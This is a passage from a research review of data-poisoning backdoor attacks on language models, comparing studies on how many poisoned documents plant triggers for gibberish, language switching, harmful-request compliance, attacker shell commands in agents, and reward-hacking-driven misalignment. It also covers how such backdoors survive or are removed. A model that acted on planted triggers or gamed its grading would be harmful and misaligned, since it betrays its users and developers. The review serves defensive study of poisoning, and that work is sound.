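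*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that a single poisoned example can, with high probability, plant a backdoor in three simple kinds of model: linear classifiers, linear regression and a common type of neural network. Earlier proofs assumed that the attacker knows the whole clean dataset, but this one assumes knowledge only of general facts, such as the number of training examples and a bound on the size of the inputs.

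*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) gives an exact solution for a case of ordinary training in which the poisoned fraction still matters. Clean inputs belong to one of two classes and vary randomly in every direction, including the trigger's. The attacker adds a trigger of strength A, measured in standard deviations of that variation, to a share π of one class and relabels those examples. The model minimises average squared error on the resulting dataset.

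If the model is linear, the outcome depends on πA². With class centres two standard deviations either side of the boundary, clean accuracy is 97.7%. At π = 1%, their formula then requires a trigger of about 23 standard deviations for a 90% attack success rate. In the calculation based on Wang and colleagues' mixture, 3.7 standard deviations were enough to match the clean data at π = 0.1%. The linear model needs a far larger trigger because it can't respond to a large shift without also responding to ordinary variation in the same direction, so the clean data limit its response.

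Seddik and Seddik then add one squared feature, aligned with the trigger. Squaring shrinks small variations relative to large ones, and the outcome now depends on πA⁴. With a hundredth of the poison, the attacker needs a trigger 3.2 times as strong, compared with ten times for the linear model. In both cases, clean accuracy hardly changes. They also train neural networks on three image datasets. At every poisoned share, the attacker needs a weaker trigger against networks that learn their own features than against networks with fixed features.

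Seddik and Seddik describe their theory as consistent with the near-constant counts in language models. The theory does explain why models that learn features are easier to attack. But for a trigger of fixed strength, both formulas require a fixed π, so the poison count has to grow in proportion to the data. The exception is a trigger along a direction in which clean data hardly vary. Any visible trigger there is a huge number of standard deviations in size, so even a tiny π suffices. A string that never occurs in clean text is probably closer to this exception than to a faint pattern in an image.

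## Experiments that found a near-constant number of poisoned documents

In theory, a fixed number of poisoned examples could plant a trigger that never occurs in clean text. Souly and colleagues found no earlier study of language models that had tested this by varying the amount of clean data.

### Studies before 2025

In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), Wan, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned models with 770 million to 11 billion parameters on ten datasets of about 500 examples each. They inserted between 20 and 400 poisoned examples to make the models treat any text that mentions a chosen phrase, such as "James Bond", as positive. With 100 poisoned examples, a 3-billion-parameter model misclassified 92.8% of the negative texts that contained the phrase. They reported the amount of poison as a count, but every run used about 5,000 clean examples, so 100 poisoned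 ones were always about 2% of the total.

Even there, the number of poisoned examples alone didn't determine the outcome. The models were trained for ten passes through the data, and after two passes the same 100 examples produced a misclassification rate of only 21.4%. Wan and colleagues also tried to make models fail at every kind of task. Scores on unseen tasks fell by 43 to 46 points when they spread 756 poisoned examples over 36 training tasks, but by only 10.6 points when they put all 756 into two tasks, hardly more than the 8.1-point drop they measured for an unpoisoned model.

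In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) studied poisoning during pretraining and set the amount of poisoned data as a share of the training data. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, and poisoned 0.1% of those tokens (100 million). They also tried smaller shares for the easiest of their four attacks, which makes the model produce gibberish after a trigger. This attack clearly worked at 0.001% (a million tokens) and above, but not at 0.0001%.

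They considered 0.1% realistic because an attacker could alter an estimated 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, and Wikipedia made up 4.3% of a typical open training corpus, which puts the attacker's share at up to 0.27%. But this share depends on the size of the corpus. If a developer made the corpus ten times as large by adding other text, the same edits would make up 0.027% of it, unless the developer also repeated Wikipedia ten times as often.

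In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) focused on model size. They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each run used 5,000 examples, of which 0.5% to 2% were harmful. Larger models learned the harmful behaviour faster in most families, but more slowly in the Gemma 2 family. Larger models were also easier to poison in Wan and colleagues' first experiment but not in their second, and Zhang and colleagues found a clear effect of size for only one of their four attacks.

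None of these studies can show whether an attack needs a fixed number or a fixed share of poisoned examples, because the training set size stayed the same. If the training set always has 5,000 examples, then 50 poisoned examples are always 1% of it. The same limitation applies to the main comparisons by Hu and colleagues in 2026, who trained all their models on 100 billion tokens.

### Pretraining from scratch

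Souly and colleagues announced their results on 9 October 2025. The work was a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and OATML, a machine-learning group at Oxford.

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice their optimal amounts. This gave eight combinations of model and corpus, with corpora ranging from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. For each combination, they planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in the corpus. They ran each setup three times with different random seeds, producing 72 models in total.

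The experiments used the gibberish attack from Zhang and colleagues. The trigger was the word SUDO in angle brackets. Each poisoned document contained the beginning of an ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. Souly and colleagues chose this attack because they could measure its effect at any point in pretraining, whereas a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests shows up only after a developer has trained the model to refuse them.

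To score a model, the researchers had it continue 300 clean excerpts, with and without the trigger, and compared the average perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity here measures how random the model's own output is, rather than how badly the model predicts clean text. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a success because the text is then noticeably degraded. The average doesn't show how many of the 300 prompts set off the backdoor, so it isn't an attack success rate.

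The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and worked at every size with 250, with a final increase in perplexity above 200. The 250 documents make up 0.0035% of the tokens in the 600-million-parameter model's corpus and 0.00016% in the 13-billion-parameter model's. If the attack had also needed 0.0035% of the larger model's corpus, it would have taken about 5,400 documents.

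Anthropic also published curves showing how the attack developed during training. The table gives approximate readings from these curves for the runs with 250 poisoned documents and the optimal amount of training text.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned share of tokens | Poisoned documents seen when the backdoor appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 190 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 110 |
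| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 140–150 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 140–150 |

The backdoor appeared latest in the model with the highest poisoned share. That model also had the weakest backdoor at the end of training, with an increase in perplexity of about 240, compared with 400 to 500 for the two largest models. With 500 poisoned documents, the backdoor began to appear at all four sizes after the model had trained on roughly 100 to 125 of them, and the four curves overlap so much that they are hard to tell apart.

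These readings help explain why 100 documents failed, since those runs ended just before the point at which the others began to change. Souly and colleagues didn't try any number between 100 and 250, so "about 250" is the smallest count they found to work, and perhaps 150 or 200 would have been enough for some of the models.

When the backdoor appears is also hard to explain by the share of poisoned data alone. The poison is scattered at random, so its share of the data seen is about the same after a tenth of training as at the end, while the number of poisoned documents seen keeps growing. The backdoor appeared 45% to 75% of the way through training with 250 poisoned documents and 20% to 25% of the way through with 500, so its timing doesn't depend only on how well the model predicts text.

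The threshold lies somewhere between 168,000 tokens (100 documents) and 420,000 tokens (250 documents). Zhang and colleagues had found a threshold between 100,000 and a million tokens for much the same behaviour. The two ranges are compatible, although Zhang and colleagues wrote their poison as conversations and measured its effect only after further training.

### Model size and clean data

The comparison from 600 million to 13 billion parameters increases model size and clean data together. Bowen and colleagues found that larger models were more susceptible to poisoning in most families, which could mask some of the dilution from the extra clean data. For example, if 22 times as much clean data raised the required number of poisoned documents by half, but the larger model needed a third fewer, the number would look constant. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that model size may contribute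 to their result in this way.

The runs with half and twice the optimal amount of text don't have this problem, because the model size stays the same. Anthropic's curves for the 600-million-parameter model rise after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents at all three corpus sizes. For the 2-billion-parameter model, they rise after roughly 100 to 200.

The amount of clean data varied by a factor of four, from half to twice the optimum. If the required count were proportional to n, it would have quadrupled, which the curves rule out. If it grew as the square root of n, it would have doubled, which would probably also have been visible. Much slower growth would not have been visible. For example, a count that grew as the tenth root of n would have risen by only 15%, well within the variation between runs.

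The count might stay constant because clean data has no effect, or because the effects of more clean data and a larger model cancel out. Which explanation is right matters to developers who train a small model on far more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends, but not to those who always scale the model and the data together. At a fixed model size, Souly and colleagues tested 10 to 40 tokens per parameter, far below the several hundred that some developers use.

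### Poisoning rate, batch density and timing

Pretraining from scratch is expensive, so Souly and colleagues ran further tests on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. Its developers published checkpoints, copies of the model saved at different points in its training, and experimenters can resume training from any of them. The planted behaviour was now a switch from English to German after the trigger. This is harder than producing gibberish because the model has to produce a different kind of coherent text. They measured the attack success rate, the share of triggered continuations that changed language.

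In each run, training resumed from the halfway point for 300 steps, with a poisoned share between 0.1% and 5%. Runs with different shares had similar success rates once they had seen the same number of poisoned sequences, even though those with lower shares had seen much more clean text by then. But with 1,024 sequences in a batch, a run at 0.1% contains only about 300 poisoned sequences and one at 5% contains about 15,000, so the two can be compared only over the first 300 poisoned sequences.

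Souly and colleagues compared batches in which 10%, 25% or 50% of the sequences were poisoned, and found that the model needed more poisoned sequences in total at the higher densities. They therefore suggested that a model may need a certain number of training steps on poisoned data. At a given density, it hardly mattered whether a poisoned batch came at every step, every second step or every fifth. Density is unlikely to matter for 250 documents scattered through a large corpus, because they rarely share a batch.

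Souly and colleagues also tested whether the amount of clean data a model sees before the poison matters. They took copies of Pythia after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 training steps, the last almost at the end of pretraining, and trained each on ten batches of only poisoned data. All three copies had the same learning rate, which controls the size of the adjustment at each step. The attack reached a high success rate on all three after four batches, although the first copy had seen about 73 billion tokens of clean text and the last about 300 billion. With Pythia's original learning rates, which were higher earlier in training, the attack needed roughly the same number of batches, but the results were noisier.

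Four full batches contain 4,096 poisoned sequences, 16 times as many as the 250 documents that were enough to make a model produce gibberish, but the model trained on them for only four steps. Neither the number of documents nor the number of poisoned steps from one experiment applies to the other, perhaps because so much else differed between them.

The poison caused little untargeted damage. On eight standard benchmarks, the accuracy of a backdoored Pythia was within one percentage point of the original's. The model sometimes switched to German after strings that merely resembled the trigger, but this became rare again after further training on clean data.

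### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning takes much less compute than pretraining, so Souly and colleagues could vary the amount of data over a wider range. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The planted behaviour was to comply with harmful requests that contained the trigger and refuse all others. The attack success rate depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on dataset size, even though a hundred poisoned examples would be 10% of the smallest dataset and 0.1% of the largest.

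The make-up of the datasets weakens this result somewhat. Apart from the poison, they contained harmless instructions and examples in which the model refuses a harmful request that lacks the trigger. Souly and colleagues always used as many refusals as poisoned examples. With 100 poisoned examples, every dataset had 100 refusals, while the number of harmless instructions rose from 800 in the smallest dataset to 99,800 in the largest. The added instructions contain little information about how to treat a harmful request, and the experiment doesn't show whether adding thousands of refusals would have made the backdoor harder to plant.

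Souly and colleagues avoided this weakness in a test on GPT-3.5-turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service to answer in German when a question contained the trigger. The clean examples were the same kind of question without the trigger, answered in English, so the relevant clean data grew by a factor of about 100 from the smallest dataset to the largest. With 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples in total, the success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, which is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.05% to 0.09% of the largest.

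Souly and colleagues also repeated the harmful-request experiment on GPT-3.5-turbo. The amount of clean data again made little difference, but the attack took more poisoned examples than it did on Llama. They couldn't determine why, because OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning method.

In both the Llama and the GPT-3.5 experiments, the trigger was a sequence of three Latin-sounding words that ordinary text is very unlikely to contain. Conditional contamination, the share of examples containing the trigger that are poisoned, was therefore about 100% at every dataset size, and presumably in the pretraining runs too. So Souly and colleagues didn't test whether clean examples containing the trigger would dilute the poison.

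### How the required count grows

The number is only "near" constant because, in fine-tuning, it seemed to rise slightly with the size of the dataset. To describe the trend, Souly and colleagues used symbolic regression, a method in which a computer searches for simple formulas that fit the data. For the language-switching experiment on GPT-3.5-turbo, it produced

$$s=\left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{m}},$$

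where s is the attack success rate, n the size of the dataset and m the number of poisoned examples. The required count follows in three steps:

1. Taking logarithms of both sides gives ln(1/s) = 0.9^m × ln(n/2).
2. Dividing by ln(n/2) leaves 0.9^m on its own. As n grows, 0.9^m has to shrink to keep s the same, but only in proportion to 1/ln(n/2).
3. Taking logarithms again gives

$$m=\frac{1}{\ln(1/0.9)}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{\ln(n/2)}{\ln(1/s)}\right).$$

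The count therefore grows like log log n, the logarithm of a logarithm, which is extremely slow. The formula isn't suitable for calculating m itself, because its coefficients are rounded and m is very sensitive to the exact value of the 0.9. But the 0.9 cancels when one compares two datasets at the same success rate. For s = 80%, the required count at 100,000 examples relative to that at 1,000 is

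$$\frac{\ln\big(\ln 50{,}000/\ln 1.25\big)}{\ln\big(\ln 500/\ln 1.25\big)}\approx\frac{3.88}{3.33}\approx 1.17.$$

With 100 times as much data, an attacker would thus need about 17% more poison. The attacker would need 100 times as much poison if the count grew in proportion to n, ten times as much if it grew as the square root of n, and 67% more if it grew in proportion to the plain logarithm of n.

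The experiment can rule out the first two alternatives but is too coarse to establish growth as slow as log log n. A 17% increase on a count between 50 and 90 is about 8 to 15 examples. Around the threshold, Souly and colleagues tried counts ten apart, with two or three runs each. Away from the threshold, they ran the largest dataset only once per count. Even a 67% increase, say from 52 to 87, would fit within the range they report.

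They are cautious about the formulas because many functions look alike over the range they tested, and a small change in the data or in the operations the search may use can produce a different formula. They also set out to choose the simplest formula that included all the variables, so n appearing in it is not by itself evidence that n matters. The formula for Llama has the same log log form, but the one for the Pythia runs doesn't contain n.

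### Learning rate and order

Some training settings affected the number of poisoned examples needed far more than the amount of clean data did. With a dataset of 1,000 examples, lowering GPT-3.5-turbo's learning rate by a factor of 16 raised the number needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. Llama showed the same tendency. The number is nearly constant only if the developer trains in the same way each time, and an attacker usually can't know the learning rate in advance.

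Souly and colleagues also varied where the poison appeared in Llama's fine-tuning data. It worked best when shuffled among the harmless instructions, rather than placed all at the beginning or all at the end. Shuffling is also the most likely arrangement in practice, since developers normally shuffle their data.

Poison at the beginning was mostly ineffective, because the harmless instructions that followed wore the backdoor away. Poison at the end worked well with 100 or more examples but not with 20. The failure with 20 surprised Souly and colleagues, since the same 20 examples had some lasting effect when they came first. They suspect that fine-tuning on harmless instructions changes the model so that the backdoor is harder to learn afterwards. In support of this, the model needed fewer poisoned examples at the end if about 1,000 harmless examples came before them than if about 10,000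 did, so the required count did depend on the amount of clean data in this arrangement.

These results came from training with a constant learning rate. When Souly and colleagues instead reduced the rate steadily to a very low level, as developers often do, poisoned documents shuffled into the training data worked about as well as before, but those placed at the end no longer worked.

### Replications

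Other groups have since found similar thresholds in fine-tuning. *The 'Sure' Trap* (Tan, Huang and Li, 2025) reports a sharp threshold at about 50 poisoned examples, which hardly changed between 1,000 and 10,000 training examples or between models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately in 161 runs and found that the number of poisoned examples predicted success, but their share of the data did not. No run succeeded with fewer than about 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half the data. Success became common from about 1,000, and near the threshold it depended on the random seed.

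Clarke and colleagues likewise found that an attack needed a minimum number of poisoned examples, regardless of how many clean ones they added. But above that minimum, the amount of clean data considerably affected the outcome.

The table lists the experiments that varied the amount of clean data and for which a threshold is known.

| Experiment | Stage | Clean or total data | Poison needed |
|---|---|---|---|
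| Souly and colleagues, gibberish | Pretraining from scratch | 6 to 260 billion tokens | More than 100 documents, at most 250 |
| Souly and colleagues, German on Pythia | Resumed pretraining | 73 to 300 billion tokens beforehand | About 4,100 sequences, in four batches |
| Souly and colleagues, German on GPT-3.5-turbo | Fine-tuning | 1,000 to 100,000 examples | 50 to 90 examples |
| Tan and colleagues | Fine-tuning | 1,000 to 10,000 examples | About 50 examples |
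| Pallakonda and colleagues | Fine-tuning | About 800 to 3,200 clean examples | About 750 to 1,000 examples |

Within each row, the amount of poison needed changes little or not at all as the clean data grows. Between rows, it ranges from about 50 to about 4,100. Two rows concern the same behaviour, a switch to German, but differ by a factor of at least 45. Experiments have replicated the finding that the count is insensitive to the amount of clean data, but only the experiment that produced the number 250 supports that specific figure.

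The replications are also narrower than the original. Tan and colleagues varied the total amount of data by a factor of ten, and Pallakonda and colleagues varied the clean data by a factor of four. Both tested fine-tuning, where the whole dataset is smaller than a single pretraining batch or not much larger. The evidence for pretraining from scratch, the case most exposed to the public web, still comes mainly from Souly and colleagues' 72 models.

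### Larger models and harder behaviours

Anthropic describes gibberish as a low-stakes behaviour and leaves open whether the pattern extends to more complex behaviours, such as inserting flaws into code, which earlier research had found harder to plant. Souly and colleagues also raise the possibility that more complex behaviours require more poison. The higher threshold that Pallakonda and colleagues found might be an example, but their model and training method also differed. The required count could rise with complexity and still be independent of n, so whether clean data dilutes the poison is a separate question.

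Souly and colleagues measured most of their backdoors immediately after the poisoned training, which doesn't show that the backdoors would survive in a finished product. They still conclude that attacks become easier as models grow, because a larger corpus gives an attacker more places to plant documents while the number required stays about the same. Their experiments support only the claim about the number required. The researchers put the poisoned documents straight into the training data, so they didn't test whether it is easier to get 250 documents into a large corpus than into a small one. Anthropic considers access to the training data, rather than the number of documents, to be the main obstacle for attackers.

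Current training corpora can also be much larger than those in these experiments. The Olmo 3 training mix has about 23 times as many tokens as the corpus of the 13-billion-parameter model, the largest model tested. That increase is about as large as the one from the smallest to the largest Chinchilla-optimal model that Souly and colleagues trained. If 250 documents of the same length were still enough, they would make up about 0.000007% of the Olmo 3 tokens. Nothing in the results suggests that the required count would start to rise in proportion to the data, but none of these experiments tested a corpus that large.

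## Results in which the proportion or the clean data still matters

Anthropic limited its claim about 250 documents to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviours. An attacker may instead want, for example, to reduce the model's general quality or to plant a backdoor that still works after the developer has turned the pretrained model into a product. The kind of clean data also matters, because some of it helps the attacker.

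### Damage to ordinary performance

Halder and colleagues trained models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text mixed with poisoned sequences. Each sequence contained a fixed trigger, followed by random characters in some runs and by French text in others. They measured Δ, the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, and ignored any backdoor the poisoned sequences might plant. Because they wanted to see a general loss of quality, they used larger contamination fractions than backdoor researchers usually do.

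Over the range they tested, the damage roughly followed a power law,

$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a},$$

with ε counted in tokens. The exponent a was not a whole number. Both C and a drifted during training, and at the end of the planned training both were higher for larger models. A higher C means more damage at large fractions, but a higher a means that the damage falls away faster as ε shrinks, so larger models need not be more fragile when there is little poison.

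The fractional exponent is surprising because simple models of training give a = 2. Suppose a model has one parameter θ, its loss on clean data is θ²/2, and its loss on poisoned data is (θ − 1)²/2. Clean training sets θ to 0. Training on the mixture minimises

$$(1-\varepsilon)\frac{\theta^2}{2}+\varepsilon\,\frac{(\theta-1)^2}{2},$$

and the minimum lies at θ = ε. The parameter has moved in proportion to the poison, but the clean loss is flat at its minimum, so it rises only by ε²/2. Ten times as much poison does a hundred times as much damage.

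Halder and colleagues proved that this holds for any number of parameters if the losses are smooth (in the strict sense of having a convergent power series) and the clean loss curves upwards in every direction from its minimum. The parameters then shift in proportion to ε, and the clean loss generally rises in proportion to ε², like the floor on the median's squared error. A true fractional exponent can therefore occur only if one of these conditions fails.

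### How heavy tails change the exponent

Their proposed culprit is heavy-tailed data, in which rare examples are extreme and carry a lot of the information. Imagine a learner that estimates an average from such data and protects itself by clipping every value at a threshold τ. If the share of clean values above u falls like u^(−q), clipping biases the average by about τ^(−(q−1)). A lower threshold discards more of the useful tail, while a higher one gives each poisoned value more influence. Poison at the threshold shifts the average by about ετ, and the damage is roughly the square of the combined error:

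$$\left(\tau^{-(q-1)}+\varepsilon\tau\right)^2.$$

The best threshold makes the two terms about equal, at τ = ε^(−1/q). The damage is then proportional to ε^(2−2/q).

With q = 2 and ε = 1%, the threshold is 10, each term is 0.1, and the damage is 0.04. With a hundredth of the poison, the threshold rises to 100, each term falls to 0.01, and the damage to 0.0004. The damage also falls by a factor of 100, so the exponent is 1 instead of 2. For q = 4 it is 1.5, and it approaches 2 as the tail gets lighter. The fractional power appears because the threshold depends on ε, which the proof for smooth losses doesn't allow.

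This calculation assumes plenty of clean data for everything the model has to learn. Halder and colleagues also solved a regression problem in which each example carries information about only one of many features. If each feature has just a few clean examples, a single poisoned one can badly distort it. The damage from poison is then about ετ², because ε determines how many features are poisoned and τ² is the squared error on each. Clipping adds an error of about τ^(−q), and balancing the two gives an exponent of q/(q + 2), which is 0.5 for q = 2. In their simulations with q = 2, the fitted exponent fell from 1.0 to 0.5 as the ratio of features to examples increased.

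The link to language models is more speculative. Halder and colleagues argue that stopping training after a finite time resembles clipping, because training moves the parameters slowly in directions where the loss is nearly flat, which are also the directions where poison can push them furthest. They found a heavy-tailed spread of such directions in a model with 168 million parameters. To get a fractional exponent, they have to assume that training lasts about as long as a crossover time that grows as ε shrinks, but in their experiments they trained models of the same size on the same schedule at every poison rate. For any fixed training length, their formula has only ε and ε² terms, and over a limited range of ε the sum of those terms might be hard to distinguish from a power between 1 and 2.

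### The same damage with a fixed number of poisoned tokens

For an attacker with a fixed budget, the exact exponent matters less than its sign. With m and n counted in tokens, the damage is Δ ≈ C(m/n)^a. If m stays fixed while n grows a thousandfold, the damage shrinks by a factor of about 1000^a for any positive a.

| Exponent a | Damage shrinks by a factor of |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 |
| 1 | 1,000 |
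| 1.5 | 32,000 |
| 2 | 1,000,000 |

To do a given amount of damage Δ\*, the attacker needs

$$m^*=n\left(\frac{\Delta^*}{C}\right)^{1/a},$$

which is proportional to n for every positive a. This is the fixed-fraction hypothesis, whatever the cause of the exponent.

The calculation treats C and a as constants, although both change with model size and training time. Halder and colleagues didn't test the calculation by holding m fixed, and they warn that their law may not extend to very small ε. Still, their solvable model gives the same answer in both regimes. If the features and the examples increase together, a fixed number of poisoned examples affects a shrinking share of the features. If only the clean examples increase, the poison affects the same number of features, but each of them has more clean examples to outweigh the poison.

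Backdoor experiments suggest that poisoning does little damage to a model's general ability, even at fractions far above those in the 250-document runs. Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus, or 100 million tokens. Their poisoned models with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned model.

### Backdoors that must survive further training

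Those poisoned tokens did have an effect on inputs with the trigger, and it lasted through the whole process of making an agent. After pretraining, Hu and colleagues put each model through three stages of clean training:

1. Supervised fine-tuning on about 150,000 example answers, many of them shell commands.
2. Preference training on about 9,400 pairs of better and worse answers, chosen for safety.
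3. Reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks that a program could check automatically.

The two triggers they tested were a row of ten unusual full stops, which ordinary text doesn't contain, and any file path containing "anthropic". The table gives the share of prompts on which a 4-billion-parameter model produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries, averaged over three runs with 0.1% poison.

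| Trigger | After pretraining | After fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare string | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |
| File path | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |

The low rates after pretraining don't rule out a backdoor, because the model hasn't yet learned the chat format of the test prompts and rarely produces a usable command of any kind. Fine-tuning teaches it the format, which makes the backdoor visible. These figures therefore don't measure how much of the backdoor fine-tuning removed, but the last two stages removed little.

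The final rates per try were 1.8% for the rare string and 50.9% for the file path. The test prompts differed, so these rates don't show that ordinary triggers are easier to plant than rare ones. The prompts with file paths were requests to set something up, for which downloading and running a script is a plausible answer. The rare string appeared alongside unrelated jobs, such as checking when some files last changed.

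Larger models were more susceptible. With the corpus and the poison held fixed, success with the file path rose from 13.1% at 600 million parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. Success with the rare string also rose with model size, but the rates were lower.

### Less poison in the same corpus

Hu and colleagues then reduced the proportion of poisoned data for the largest model, using the rare string and the same 100 billion tokens. After all the training, the backdoor worked on 20.0% of prompts with 0.1% poisoned data, 0.8% with 0.01% (50,000 documents), and 1.4% with 0.0005% (2,500 documents).

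Each of these figures comes from a single run. The 20.0% is the highest of the three runs at that rate, which averaged 10.5% and went as low as 3.8%, so the drop may be less steep than it looks. The two low figures amount to 8 and 14 prompts out of 1,000. That difference could easily be chance, and there is no reason to think that 2,500 documents work better than 50,000. But neither result is zero, and the same models never produced the command on the same tasks without the trigger.

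The experiment used a single corpus size, so it can't separate the two hypotheses, but it does show that the amount of poison still mattered far above 250 documents. The 0.1% run contained about 500,000 poisoned documents, and the backdoor almost disappeared with a tenth as many.

### Document counts on separate corpora

Hu and colleagues also ran a test that comes closer to separating the effect of count from that of fraction. They gave each model its own Chinchilla-optimal corpus and planted 250, 2,500 or 50,000 poisoned documents in it, but did not test every count on every model. The table combines these runs with the earlier ones for the rare string. Each result comes from a single run, and the success rates again allow 32 tries.

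| Parameters | Corpus (tokens) | Poisoned documents | Poisoned share | Success after all training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 15 billion | 250 | 0.0003% | 0.0% |
| 600 million | 15 billion | 2,500 | 0.003% | 0.1% |
| 600 million | 15 billion | 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 250 | 0.0001% | 0.0% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
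| 4 billion | 100 billion | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | About 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% |

The three runs with 50,000 poisoned documents are the most informative. The attack's success rate was 20.8% on the middle-sized model and below 1% on the other two. The rates should be similar or rise with model size if only the count mattered, and should be highest for the smallest model, whose corpus has the largest poisoned share, if only the fraction did. A peak in the middle could arise if larger models are more susceptible but a lower fraction weakens the attack, though three single runs can't support that explanation.

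Another comparison suggests that chance plays a large part. Three runs of the 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens with 0.1% poison averaged 4.0%, and the best reached 9.4%. The run in the table had a tenth as many poisoned documents and a quarter of the poisoned share, yet its result was more than twice as high as the best of those three. Neither the fixed-count nor the fixed-fraction hypothesis predicts this, so the tables don't favour either one.

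The runs do show that 250 documents are not always enough. The attack failed completely in all five runs with that number, two using the rare string and three using the file path. Part of the reason may be that the documents were short. At 0.01% of 100 billion tokens, 50,000 documents average only 200 tokens each, so 250 of them contain about 50,000 tokens of poison, against 420,000 in the experiments of Souly and colleagues. The fairest comparison is with the runs that used 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens, where the success rate was still only 0% to 1.4%.

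The behaviour is also harder to plant. A million tokens of poison were enough for Zhang and colleagues' gibberish backdoor to survive later training, but Hu and colleagues used ten million in their 0.01% run and saw almost no effect.

### What removes a backdoor

Souly and colleagues tested whether a backdoor survives a different kind of later training. They planted a backdoor with 250 poisoned examples, then trained the model on examples that showed it how to ignore the trigger. Between 50 and 100 of these examples weakened the backdoor considerably, and 2,000 almost removed it. Hu and colleagues used far more training data, all of it clean, but the file-path backdoor still worked on over 90% of prompts.

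The results probably differ because of whether the clean data contains the trigger. An example that teaches a model to ignore a trigger has to include it, while a general collection of shell commands and safe answers presumably includes no rows of unusual full stops and few paths with Anthropic's name. If Souly and colleagues had mixed their 2,000 corrective examples with the 250 poisoned ones, conditional contamination would have been about 11%. They trained on the corrective examples after the poisoned ones, and order matters, so their result doesn't quite test whether clean examples with the trigger dilute the poison. It does suggest that a fairly small number of corrective examples can have a large effect, though a developer can only write them after finding the trigger.

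Clean data without the trigger sometimes removes a backdoor too. It mostly did when Souly and colleagues put all the poison at the beginning of a fine-tuning run. The amount of poison an attacker needs may therefore depend on how much clean training comes later, even if it doesn't depend on the size of the original corpus. Hu and colleagues gave every model the same later training, so their results don't show whether the amount of later training matters.

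### Clean examples that strengthen a backdoor

In some experiments by Clarke and colleagues, the poison hardly worked without clean data. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 970 examples. The poisoned examples were answers that exploited the stated grading criterion instead of doing the task well. Their trigger was a system prompt (a standing instruction) that gave the model the sole goal of passing the grading script. The clean examples were the original model's answers to similar tasks under an ordinary prompt.

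Clarke and colleagues then asked unrelated questions and had another model judge whether the answers were misaligned (roughly, harmful or hostile). When all 970 examples were poisoned, 6.7% of answers under the trigger were misaligned, not much more than the untrained model's 4.3%. When only 20% were poisoned, or about 194 examples, the rate was 15.7% with the trigger and 4.5% without it. Replacing most of the poisoned examples with clean ones thus increased misalignment under the trigger.

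In other experiments, they kept the poison fixed and added clean data to it.

| Planted behaviour | Poisoned examples | Success without added clean data | Clean examples added | Success with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering in German | 5,000 | 0% | 100,000 | 72.0% |
| Writing like someone from the 19th century | 600 | 8.1% | 20,000 | 71.9% |
| Classifying other digits as 7 | 500 | 9.8% | 9,000 | 60.5% |

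In the German experiment, the poisoned examples were lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A copy of the same model, instructed to answer in German, wrote the lists, which contained no German words. A model can still pick up traits from the outputs of a copy of itself, an effect known as subliminal learning. After training on the mixture, the model answered in German when a prompt mentioned Michael and in English otherwise.

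Longer training doesn't explain the result. Clarke and colleagues trained a model on only the poisoned examples for as many steps as the largest mixture required, and it never answered in German. With twenty times as many poisoned examples and no clean ones, it answered in German at most 4.0% of the time. Conditional contamination can't explain the result either. The clean examples never mention the trigger, Michael, so the poisoned share of examples with the trigger is always 100%.

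The clean data has to resemble the poison. In the digit experiment, the poisoned images were the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch, labelled 7. Adding clean images of the same digits strengthened the backdoor. Adding the same number of correctly labelled images of other digits weakened it slightly, from 9.8% to 6.2%. In the grading experiment, replacing the clean answers with general instructions lowered the misaligned share from 15.7% to 9.7%, and replacing them with mathematics problems lowered it to 6.0%.

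### A small regression example

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect using a regression with two features. In the German experiment, the features are the task, continuing a list of numbers, and the trigger, the name Michael. Every poisoned example contains both, so those examples alone can't determine which feature goes with German. A clean example contains the task without the name, and its author had no German instruction.

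Let the trait have strength 1 in poisoned examples and 0 in clean ones. The model attributes an amount t of the trait to the task and an amount g to the trigger. With m poisoned examples and k clean ones, it minimises

$$m(1-t-g)^2+k\,t^2+a\,t^2+c\,g^2.$$

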